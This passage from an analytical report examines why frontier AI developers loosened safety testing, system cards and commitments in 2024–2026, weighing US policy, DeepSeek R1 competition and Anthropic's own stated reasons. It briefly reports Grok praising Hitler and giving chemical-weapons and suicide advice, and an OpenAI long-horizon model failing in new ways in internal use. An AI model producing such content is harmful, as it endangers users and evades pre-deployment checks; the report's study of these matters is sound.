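| Trump has won | 10 | 3.2 weeks |

In this example, more than a third of the cut happens before the election. Someone who compared 2025 with late 2024 would miss that part and underestimate the effect of the policy turn. They might also mistake the earlier cut for an independent trend.

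There is little evidence that developers loosened their safety practices in anticipation of a Republican government. Most of the weakening at OpenAI happened before the Republican platform appeared and more than five months before the election. Kahn's sources blamed product launches and the struggle over Altman's job, and none of them mentioned the election. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements six weeks after the Republicans adopted the platform, which would be odd if they were already preparing for a government that would ask less of them, though they may have wanted good relations with whoever won.

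Anthropic's October policy also suggests that the company expected federal interest to continue. Anthropic promised to notify the government about more dangerous models and said it would probably share test results with officials if it kept such a model from the public. It also described the policy as a way of meeting its White House commitments. It had little reason to mention those commitments if it expected them to lose their importance within months.

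On 29 September 2024, 16 days before Anthropic's new policy took effect, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. The veto might have made the company more comfortable with looser rules, but the 18-page policy drew on a year of internal review and was probably almost finished by then.

Developers had much better reason to expect the policy turn in the eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration than before the vote. Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash without a model card in that period, and this is the best candidate for a change made in anticipation. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4o without its system card in May, so developers sometimes published safety reports late for other reasons.

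## Commercial competition and the release of DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, so timing alone cannot show whether a developer that cut its testing that spring was reacting to US policy or to DeepSeek. Competition is a good explanation for rushed tests and late safety reports, which happened under both presidents. The evidence that R1 itself caused them is weaker. Before R1 came out, OpenAI had already scheduled the model that the press linked to R1, and American developers lost little share on one large marketplace over the following year.

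### A cheap rival with open weights

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1, and test scores in maths and science were broadly consistent with this. R1 stood out for its price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares what developers charged per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

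| Model | Price for text the model reads | Price for text it writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and later analysts doubted the company's claims. But if the figure was even roughly right, new competitors could reach the frontier for far less money than American developers had assumed.

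DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and use them commercially. Any company with enough chips could therefore sell access to R1, which kept the price close to the cost of renting the chips.

The open weights also weakened one argument for caution. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that R1 put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American developer. A developer that held back a similar model would therefore delay some users for less time. But this applies only to models about as capable as R1. OpenAI was preparing stronger ones, and R1's release was not a safety reason to test them less.

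Investors took several days to react. On Monday 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, wiping out close to $600 billion in value, the biggest drop ever for a US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Companies that develop models did better, with Alphabet down 4.2%, Microsoft down 2.1% and Meta up 1.9%. Taboga interprets this as a sign that investors mainly feared lower demand for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so share prices don't directly measure how much R1 threatened them.

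That night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "impressive" and wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor! we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He was openly promising to launch products sooner because of a rival, though he did not say which ones.

The obvious candidate is o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released four days later, but it came out on a schedule OpenAI had set before R1. Quartz reported that OpenAI had announced in December that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said the model was final and would launch in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek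 frenzy* (2025) nonetheless connected the release to DeepSeek in its headline. OpenAI (2025) said it had assessed the model's risks in the same way as o1's, and it published a system card on the day of the release.

OpenAI had planned to release the full o3 model shortly after o3-mini, but did not release it until 16 April. Deep research, an agent that OpenAI launched on 2 February without a system card, is more likely to have been released early. It launched six days after Altman's promise, and a hurried launch would explain the missing card, though this is only an inference from the dates.

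### How R1 could affect both policy and practice

A causal diagram uses boxes and arrows to show what influences what. A simple one for 2025 has four boxes: R1, federal policy, competitive pressure and safety practices. Five arrows connect them:

- R1 to competitive pressure, because developers faced a much cheaper rival
- competitive pressure to safety practices, because testing can delay a launch
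- R1 to federal policy, because officials could cite it as a reason for speed
- federal policy to safety practices, because developers expected less regulation
- federal policy to competitive pressure, because developers no longer expected rules that would also slow their rivals

R1 is a confounder in measuring the effect of policy because it could influence both policy and safety practices. A researcher who ignored it would overestimate the effect of policy. But part of R1's effect may have passed through policy. Suppose officials abandoned a planned testing rule because of R1, and a developer then tested less. Both R1 and the officials' decision caused that cut, so a researcher who excluded every change connected with R1 would underestimate the effect of policy.

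R1 could have had only a limited influence on policy, given the dates. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order more than a year before R1's release, and he signed his own order on 23 January, the day before the market reaction began. R1 is more likely to have affected later steps, such as Vance's speech in Paris and the AI Action Plan.

Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries", and his AI adviser, David Sacks, said it proved that the race would be very competitive (Meyer 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Sacks also used R1 to defend the earlier revocation of Biden's executive order. He wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Meyer pointed out that China had in fact recently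 adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

Developers used R1 in their lobbying too. In its March 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) cited R1 as evidence that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, including tests of AI models, and for protection from state laws on frontier model security. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press. Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025) reported that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was looking for ways to cut regulation after DeepSeek's success. So the diagram arguably needs a sixth arrow, from competitive pressure back to federal policy.

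R1 created pressure for regulation as well as deregulation. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that lawmakers and technology companies responded by calling for stronger controls on chip exports and clearer federal AI standards. The firm was unsure whether the administration would keep to its expected hands-off approach.

### How strong was the competition?

The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to many developers' models and can easily switch between them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales there from February 2024 to October 2026 in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They found a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

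Developers rarely responded to competition by cutting the price of an existing model. The price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year, but almost entirely because new models offered more ability per dollar. Even in the eight weeks after R1's release, posted prices barely changed. A developer that is losing customers therefore competes mainly by launching a better model, and time spent on testing delays that launch.

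Launches were frequent throughout the period. Zhang and colleagues counted about eleven new models a year in the top tenth for capability. They also found that flagship models from four developers each faced 48 to 74 rival releases of similar or better quality while on sale, and that each flagship's own developer released seven to nineteen successors. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 dates for frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek between 2024 and 2026, including two for R1. Neither count goes back to 2023, so they cannot show how much faster developers were releasing models than when GPT-4 came out.

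OpenRouter's data exclude ordinary ChatGPT users and large companies with negotiated contracts, many of whom switch models less readily. The figures therefore probably overstate how quickly customers would leave a developer's model, though consumer apps often move everyone to a new model at once.

Taboga's estimates from the same marketplace suggest that R1 did little immediate damage to the leading American developers. The last column covers closed-weight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

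| Week beginning | Total use, in trillions of tokens | Share of the four US developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 23% |

The four developers' share barely changed in the year after R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 83% of the marketplace's paid revenue in February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out. The developers' share fell sharply in 2026, although their total token sales kept growing. Executives in early 2025 did not have these later figures, so they may still have feared heavy losses and acted on that fear.

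The technical gap between the US and China was also small. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks put America's lead at three to six months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index of model ability. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first.

A quick reply like that does not necessarily mean that testing was rushed. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models until a rival acts, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of AI firms racing under a shared risk, also assumes a delay between development and release. Launch dates are therefore an imperfect guide to how fast the companies are working.

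### Do rivals' launches lead to less caution?

Economic theory gives some reason to expect safety work to affect release timing. In the model Zhang and colleagues use, each launch has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation and safety work. A company waits until its unreleased technology is far enough ahead of its current product to justify that cost. Cheaper safety work would therefore lead to smaller and more frequent releases. But this part of the model holds rivals' behaviour fixed, so it does not show how a company would respond to R1.

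Experimental evidence points more directly to rivalry as a cause of unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind an opponent led players to make less safe choices. The game was short and highly simplified, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. They also varied only the size of the risk to the player and never removed the rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without competition.

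If companies behave like these players, R1 should have had its largest effect on developers that felt overtaken. Meta is a plausible case, because its Llama models also had open weights and Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) described the company as alarmed. By late March 2025, Meta had quietly narrowed which models its safety framework covered. But the company already knew about R1 when it published the original framework in February, so R1's release alone does not explain why Meta narrowed the framework a few weeks later.

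*Racing to Release* (2026) studied modified versions of open models on the Hugging Face website. Versions released into a more crowded field attracted less attention, which gives their makers a reason to release early. But the study measured popularity and did not examine safety testing.

There is little research on frontier developers themselves, so the remaining test is to compare dates. The table lists some of the loosened practices with the date of a rival's launch. The gap between the two dates may overstate the true one, because the launch listed is not necessarily the nearest.

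| Loosened practice | Date | Rival's launch | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o after about a week of final tests | 13 May 2024 | Google event | One day before |
| Anthropic adopts a competitor clause | 15 October 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 33 days after |
| OpenAI releases deep research without a system card | 2 February 2025 | R1 | 13 days after |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | 25 March 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 26 days after |
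| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card | 14 April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | 9 days after |
| OpenAI revises its safety framework | 15 April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | 10 days after |
| OpenAI releases o3 after reportedly hurried tests | 16 April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | 11 days after |

Five of the six changes that followed a rival's launch came within four weeks of it. This is weak support for the competition explanation, because chance would produce much the same result. Zhang and colleagues found that a model in the top quarter for capability arrived in 24% of weeks. If those weeks fell at random, the probability of at least one such launch in any four weeks would be 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67%. One would therefore expect about four of the six changes to follow a launch that closely even if competition had no influence on them.

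Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with market shares. Comparable rivals appeared so often that the researchers could almost never observe a model for a month without a new one. They had to look at which models gained the lost customers instead of relying on dates.

The kind of practice that developers loosened is more informative, because competition should first affect work that delays a launch, and it did affect final tests and safety reports. There is also testimony about the hurried tests of o3, though accounts of the Financial Times investigation differ on which rivals mattered. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasised DeepSeek and other makers of open models, while The Decoder named Meta, Google and xAI.

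Competition explains the changes to safety frameworks less well. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned rivals in their competitor clauses, but many other revisions concerned internal governance or the wording of thresholds, which would not necessarily bring a launch forward. Competition also did not always delay safety reports, since OpenAI published several on time in early 2025.

### Competition before and after R1

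Competition was already fierce in 2024. GPT-4o's share of revenue on OpenRouter rose to 18% after its launch and fell below 1% within a year, as rivals released new models. OpenAI also rushed GPT-4o's final tests, eight months before R1 appeared. Competition can therefore explain why developers loosened some practices under both presidents, but it can explain why they loosened more in 2025 only if it had become stronger by then.

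R1 might have increased competitive pressure by adding a credible competitor, but the marketplace figures show no sudden loss of business. Competition alone also does not easily explain what happened in 2026. The American developers' share of use on OpenRouter fell steeply that year, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer. Serious security incidents and renewed government pressure probably outweighed the commercial disadvantages of delay, at least for a few weeks.

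Policy and competition may also have increased each other's effects. In the illustrative model of testing time, either change alone raised the share of risk remaining after testing from 10% to 20%, and both together raised it to 40%.

Without the policy change, the figure would have been 20% instead of 40%, so policy seems responsible for 20 of the 30 points of increase. The same calculation gives competition 20 points as well. These add up to more than 30 because each change raises the figure more when the other has already happened. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could have happened gives each of them 15 points, but this is a convention for dividing responsibility and does not describe what would have happened if only one of them had been absent.

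*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar problem in its model of three competing developers. The developers get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule limiting their research. If full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the commercial contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 65% of the gap. These figures come from illustrative assumptions, so the useful result is that the share explained by the contest depends on the order of removal.

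In the paper's model, a common limit on research slows every developer, but safety audits without a limit on speed do not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by hurrying. Biden's reporting requirement also set no limit on speed, so by the same reasoning, revoking it would not have made developers race faster. Losing the stricter rules they expected later could have made them race faster.

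R1 made even those future rules less able to restrain competition. OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. A federal testing rule would have had much the same weakness. Even if Biden's order had survived, American developers would have faced a strong Chinese competitor largely beyond its reach.

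## The reasons developers and their staff gave

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. The company named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons. No other frontier developer appears to have blamed politics so plainly for loosening a safety commitment. But two senior people at Anthropic attributed the decision mainly to competition and flaws in the original policy. Staff who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI that year blamed the race between companies or the culture inside them, not the government.

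### What the third policy changed

Even after the October 2024 revision, the old policy required Anthropic to hold back a model whose safeguards were not ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table draws on a comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) analysis by Williams and Freund.

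| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from state-level thieves | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | No threshold until a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
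| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Start from strict safeguards and perhaps lower them | Start from weaker safeguards and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Regular public reporting | No regular risk reports | A risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

The roadmap's goals include unconventional security research and central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic promised to grade its own progress in public, but said the goals were not hard commitments. A risk report requires outside review only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

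Anthropic mostly gave up promises about models it had not yet built, and those promises would have been the most burdensome to keep. Williams and Freund point out that it didn't lower any safeguard already in place. By August 2026, later edits had also narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, loosening the policy further on at least one important point.

### Three accounts of one decision

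In its announcement, Anthropic said that its original policy had relied on governments. The company had expected the highest thresholds to require safeguards it could not provide alone, and had hoped that by the time models reached those thresholds, everyone would see the danger and governments would help.

The first problem was that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies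 and governments to do the same.

The second problem was politics. Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" over three years of rapid AI progress, almost two of them under Biden, and that the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". Only the second claim is about the policy turn, and Anthropic did not say how much each mattered.

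The third problem was that no company could put some safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Companies would have needed that help under any president, although a different government might have offered more of it.

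In this account, policy affected practice in an unusual way. Anthropic said it had made promises expecting that governments would eventually bind its rivals too, and that this now looked unlikely. It did not say that it relaxed because officials had stopped watching. In the illustrative model of testing time, Anthropic's reason corresponds to a rise in the cost of delay, not a fall in the government penalty.

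Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). He thought a company that stopped while others continued would probably become irrelevant without making anyone safer. He also denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn. None of the remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mentions Washington.

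Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, mainly blamed the design of the old one. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered ruinously expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a strong incentive to find that its models had not reached it. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure. He also thought the old policy's more distant goals no longer motivated anyone because they were out of reach, whereas the achievable goal of ASL-3 had brought many teams together.

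Karnofsky denied that a recent loss of hope for regulation had prompted the revision. In his view, that loss was not recent. He also did not believe it had ever been wise to promise to pause unilaterally, because some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity.

Other employees put more weight on politics. Sam Bowman wrote that the company had "misjudged" how promising the environment would be for policy and coordination. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said the case for such policies had always depended on them becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Drake Thomas cited changing political will, limited adoption by other companies, and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years ahead.

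The accounts are compatible, but they imply different roles for the policy turn. If Bowman and Hubinger are right, a change in political prospects removed one of the main purposes of Anthropic's policy. On Karnofsky's account, Anthropic needed to rewrite the policy anyway. Kaplan's explanation supports a role for the policy turn only if federal rules would have restrained the competitors he had in mind.

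The drafting history fits the policy turn better than the publication date does. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February. The revision could therefore be a response to events in Washington that was published a year later. But DeepSeek also released R1 that January, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time the same month with the company's safety policy as his main job. As someone new to the role, he might have wanted to rewrite the policy under any government.

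### The dispute over broken promises

Mowshowitz accepted that abandoning the commitments might be the right decision, and he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break them in practice. But he still called it a broken promise. He argued that people had relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support the company or work there, and that the reversal would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another.

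He also disputed that the old competitor clause had already made everything conditional. That clause applied only if a rival had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic could be the first to reach one.

Some critics said that employees had personally assured them the policy was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said this had happened more than a dozen times. He said employees had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. Critics also recirculated an old comment in which Hubinger rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

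Hubinger replied that he had only defended the clarity of the text and had never said that the conditions would stay the same. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise, but said he had seen few specific examples of people who relied on one. Thomas conceded that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they were.

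This matters for measuring the effect of the policy turn, because if Anthropic was never likely to pause, dropping the commitment changed its public promises more than its future conduct. Williams and Freund were less worried by the change than others were, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic did pause some training for several weeks in August 2026, but it was responding to a security failure, and the pause may have been too limited to meet his test.

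Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then became more positive. They argued that Anthropic had three options once it believed that a pause would let less careful rivals take the lead. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the competitor clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would drop their own promises without publishing similar risk reports.

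They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasoned, the company should campaign harder for it than it had. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, went further and suggested that Anthropic had used its commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict laws. Thomas replied that the aim had been the opposite, to show that such rules worked so that legislators could adopt them.

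Anthropic could point to laws in California and New York that require developers to publish safety frameworks, though neither law mandates a pause. But Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory predicts that companies can use self-restraint to head off legislation. If Anthropic's promises had that effect, the industry's own behaviour partly created the political climate, and the company cannot treat that climate as a purely outside cause.

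### What other developers said

OpenAI usually explained its approach as learning from how its models were used. In March 2025, six weeks after the revocation of Biden's order, it published a statement on safety that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap and had therefore treated weak models with disproportionate caution, including by holding back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expected gradual progress and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, an approach it called "iterative deployment".

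Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the statement tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The timing fits the government-pressure explanation, but OpenAI gave a technical argument and did not mention a change in what officials expected. It also did not cite federal policy when it explained why it revised its safety framework a month later.

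OpenAI was still making the same argument in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, after tests before deployment had missed the failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode shows that the company learned from the failures, but also that its earlier tests were inadequate.

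By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was giving a different reason for speed. He wrote that the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI (quoted in Willison 2026). He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he supported voluntary slowing and binding rules for all companies. Like Kaplan, he treated rivals as a reason to keep going. Unlike Anthropic in its announcement, he did not cite the lack of regulation as a reason for dropping a promise.

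### What staff said on leaving

People who resign can say things that a company would not, so their explanations are a useful check on official ones.

| Person | Company and date | Main explanation | Blames government? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside "what matters most" | Not specifically |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Competition, and at OpenAI also culture | No |
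| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Culture and the pace of launches | No |

Sharma's letter, quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), is the least specific. He wrote that he had seen the pressure in himself, in the organisation and in society, which could be consistent with any of the explanations.

Coxon had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as careful. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

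Coxon described competitive pressure, but his testimony offers little evidence about 2025 because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and arrived after version 3.0. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also thought that colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive for criticising the company less likely, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

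Robinson is a better witness to change over time because he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, during both the Biden and Trump administrations, and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He said his former colleagues were clever and well-meaning, but the company's method was to release systems, find problems and fix them. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

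So Robinson was criticising the practice that OpenAI described as its way of learning. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning. The nuclear industry's voluntary safety programme had a powerful regulator behind it, so his proposal may involve government even though he did not blame a missing rule. His account also fits the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024, which suggests a culture that predates the policy turn.

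Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several other people responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Their departures alone do not show what they thought of the company's safety work.

### How much the reasons prove

A company that breaks a promise benefits from blaming someone else. Blaming rivals makes the retreat look unavoidable, and blaming Washington also supports Anthropic's long-standing request for federal rules. The claim about learning from experience is equally convenient because it presents the withdrawal as an improvement.

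On the other hand, Anthropic drew a good deal of criticism by admitting that an important part of its plan had failed. It could have kept the old wording and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It also complained about the political climate during a dispute with the Pentagon, when criticising the government carried some risk. Anthropic's willingness to accept this criticism and risk makes its explanation more credible, but does not show which of the three reasons mattered most.

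The problem of ambiguous evidence has some outside support. Chris Painter of METR thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. The competition argument dates back to at least October 2024, when Anthropic adopted its competitor clause. The political argument has less support of this kind. Anthropic still saw some hope of federal regulation in October 2024, but that does not show that losing this hope caused the revision.

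The lack of political explanations from OpenAI and Google is only weak evidence that politics did not influence them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Lawfare podcast that AI companies care about their reputation and do not want to offend the administration. Such a company would be unlikely to announce that it had reduced its safety work because the White House no longer cared. It might truthfully cite competition and leave out politics. Departing staff had less reason to hold back, but most of them worked on models and would have noticed a rushed launch more easily than a change in what executives expected from Congress.

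### Anthropic under a more supportive government

What Anthropic would have done without the policy turn depends on which policy the US would have had instead. A law requiring every developer to meet the same safeguards would have gone much further than Biden's policy, and no such law was close to passing in 2024.

| Reason for the revision | If Biden's policy had continued | If the law had bound all US developers |
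| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear whether models had passed thresholds | Remains | Remains, but the law could say who must prove what |
| Rivals would not stop | Remains, with more hope of future rules | Mostly removed at home, but not for Chinese rivals |
| One company could not provide the safeguards | Mostly remains | Smaller if national security agencies helped |
| Flaws in the original design | Remains | Remains |

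If Biden's AI policy had continued, Anthropic would still have had most of its reasons to rewrite its safety policy. It had already narrowed the pause commitment while Biden was president, and Karnofsky would probably have argued for going further.

But the prospect of federal rules might have persuaded Anthropic to wait. When some people asked why the company had not kept its old commitments until the last moment, Karnofsky answered that the commitments were distorting its work every day and that a late retreat would look worse. That answer would have been weaker if a rule binding all developers had seemed a year or two away. Karnofsky also wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that things "might be different" if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. The policy turn made that less likely, so it may well have led Anthropic to give up the pause commitment sooner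 and more completely than it otherwise would have.

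## xAI, Anthropic and the comparison between companies

If weaker government pressure loosened safety work, the developers closest to the Trump administration might have loosened most, because they had the least to fear from officials. xAI is the obvious case because its founder, Elon Musk, worked for the administration during the first months of 2025. It also has the lowest grade of the five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. But xAI had published very little about safety under Biden, and it published more after Musk left Washington than while he was there. Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the administration in court, yet it dropped its pause commitment. Closeness to the administration seems to explain little of the difference between developers.

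### xAI's record and Musk's standing in Washington

| Date | Musk, xAI and the government | xAI's safety practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | Musk starts leading the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project | |
| 10 February 2025 | | Draft safety framework |
| 10 May 2025 | | Misses its own deadline for a new version |
| End of May 2025 | Musk leaves the government | |
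| 5 June 2025 | Musk and Trump quarrel in public | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Releases Grok 4 without a system card |
| 14 July 2025 | Pentagon announces a contract worth up to $200 million | |
| 20 August 2025 | | Final framework and a card for Grok 4 |
| September 2025 | Government offers Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each | Card for Grok 4 Fast |
| November 2025 | | Card for Grok 4.1 |
| 30 December 2025 | | Framework that cites California's new law |
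| 7 April 2026 | | Card for Grok 4.20 |
| June 2026 | Pentagon tests xAI's models as a replacement for Claude | Framework without numerical limits |
| July 2026 | | Card for Grok 4.5, dated at least five days after launch |

xAI published its first safety framework while Musk was in government, which is the opposite of what the closeness explanation predicts. The likely reason is the deadline set at Seoul, which fell that same week. The draft promised little. xAI (2025) said it would apply only to models "not currently in development". In a later disclosure, xAI (2025) dated the start of Grok 4's training to around September 2024, so the draft never covered the model that caused a dispute that summer.

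xAI had also promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed the date, citing a watchdog group called the Midas Project. xAI was not unusual in falling short. In February The Midas Project (2025) had found that most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Meta and the French developer Mistral, had not kept every part of their promise.

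Musk's quarrel with Trump offers a rough test. If xAI had neglected safety reports because Musk had allies in government, it should have become more careful after the quarrel on 5 June. Five weeks later it released Grok 4 without a model card. The card and the final framework followed in August, after rival researchers had publicly attacked xAI in July and European obligations for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August, so they may not have been a delayed response to the quarrel. xAI then kept publishing cards that autumn, including the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), while Musk and Trump were reconciling.

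xAI's Pentagon contract is weak evidence of special treatment, because Anthropic and Google received contracts with the same ceiling that month and OpenAI had received one in June. The announcement came five days after Grok 4's release, which suggests that a missing safety report was not an obstacle to federal business.

### The dispute over Grok 4

In the week xAI released Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler on Musk's social network X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that the company had published no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He also complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic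 Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

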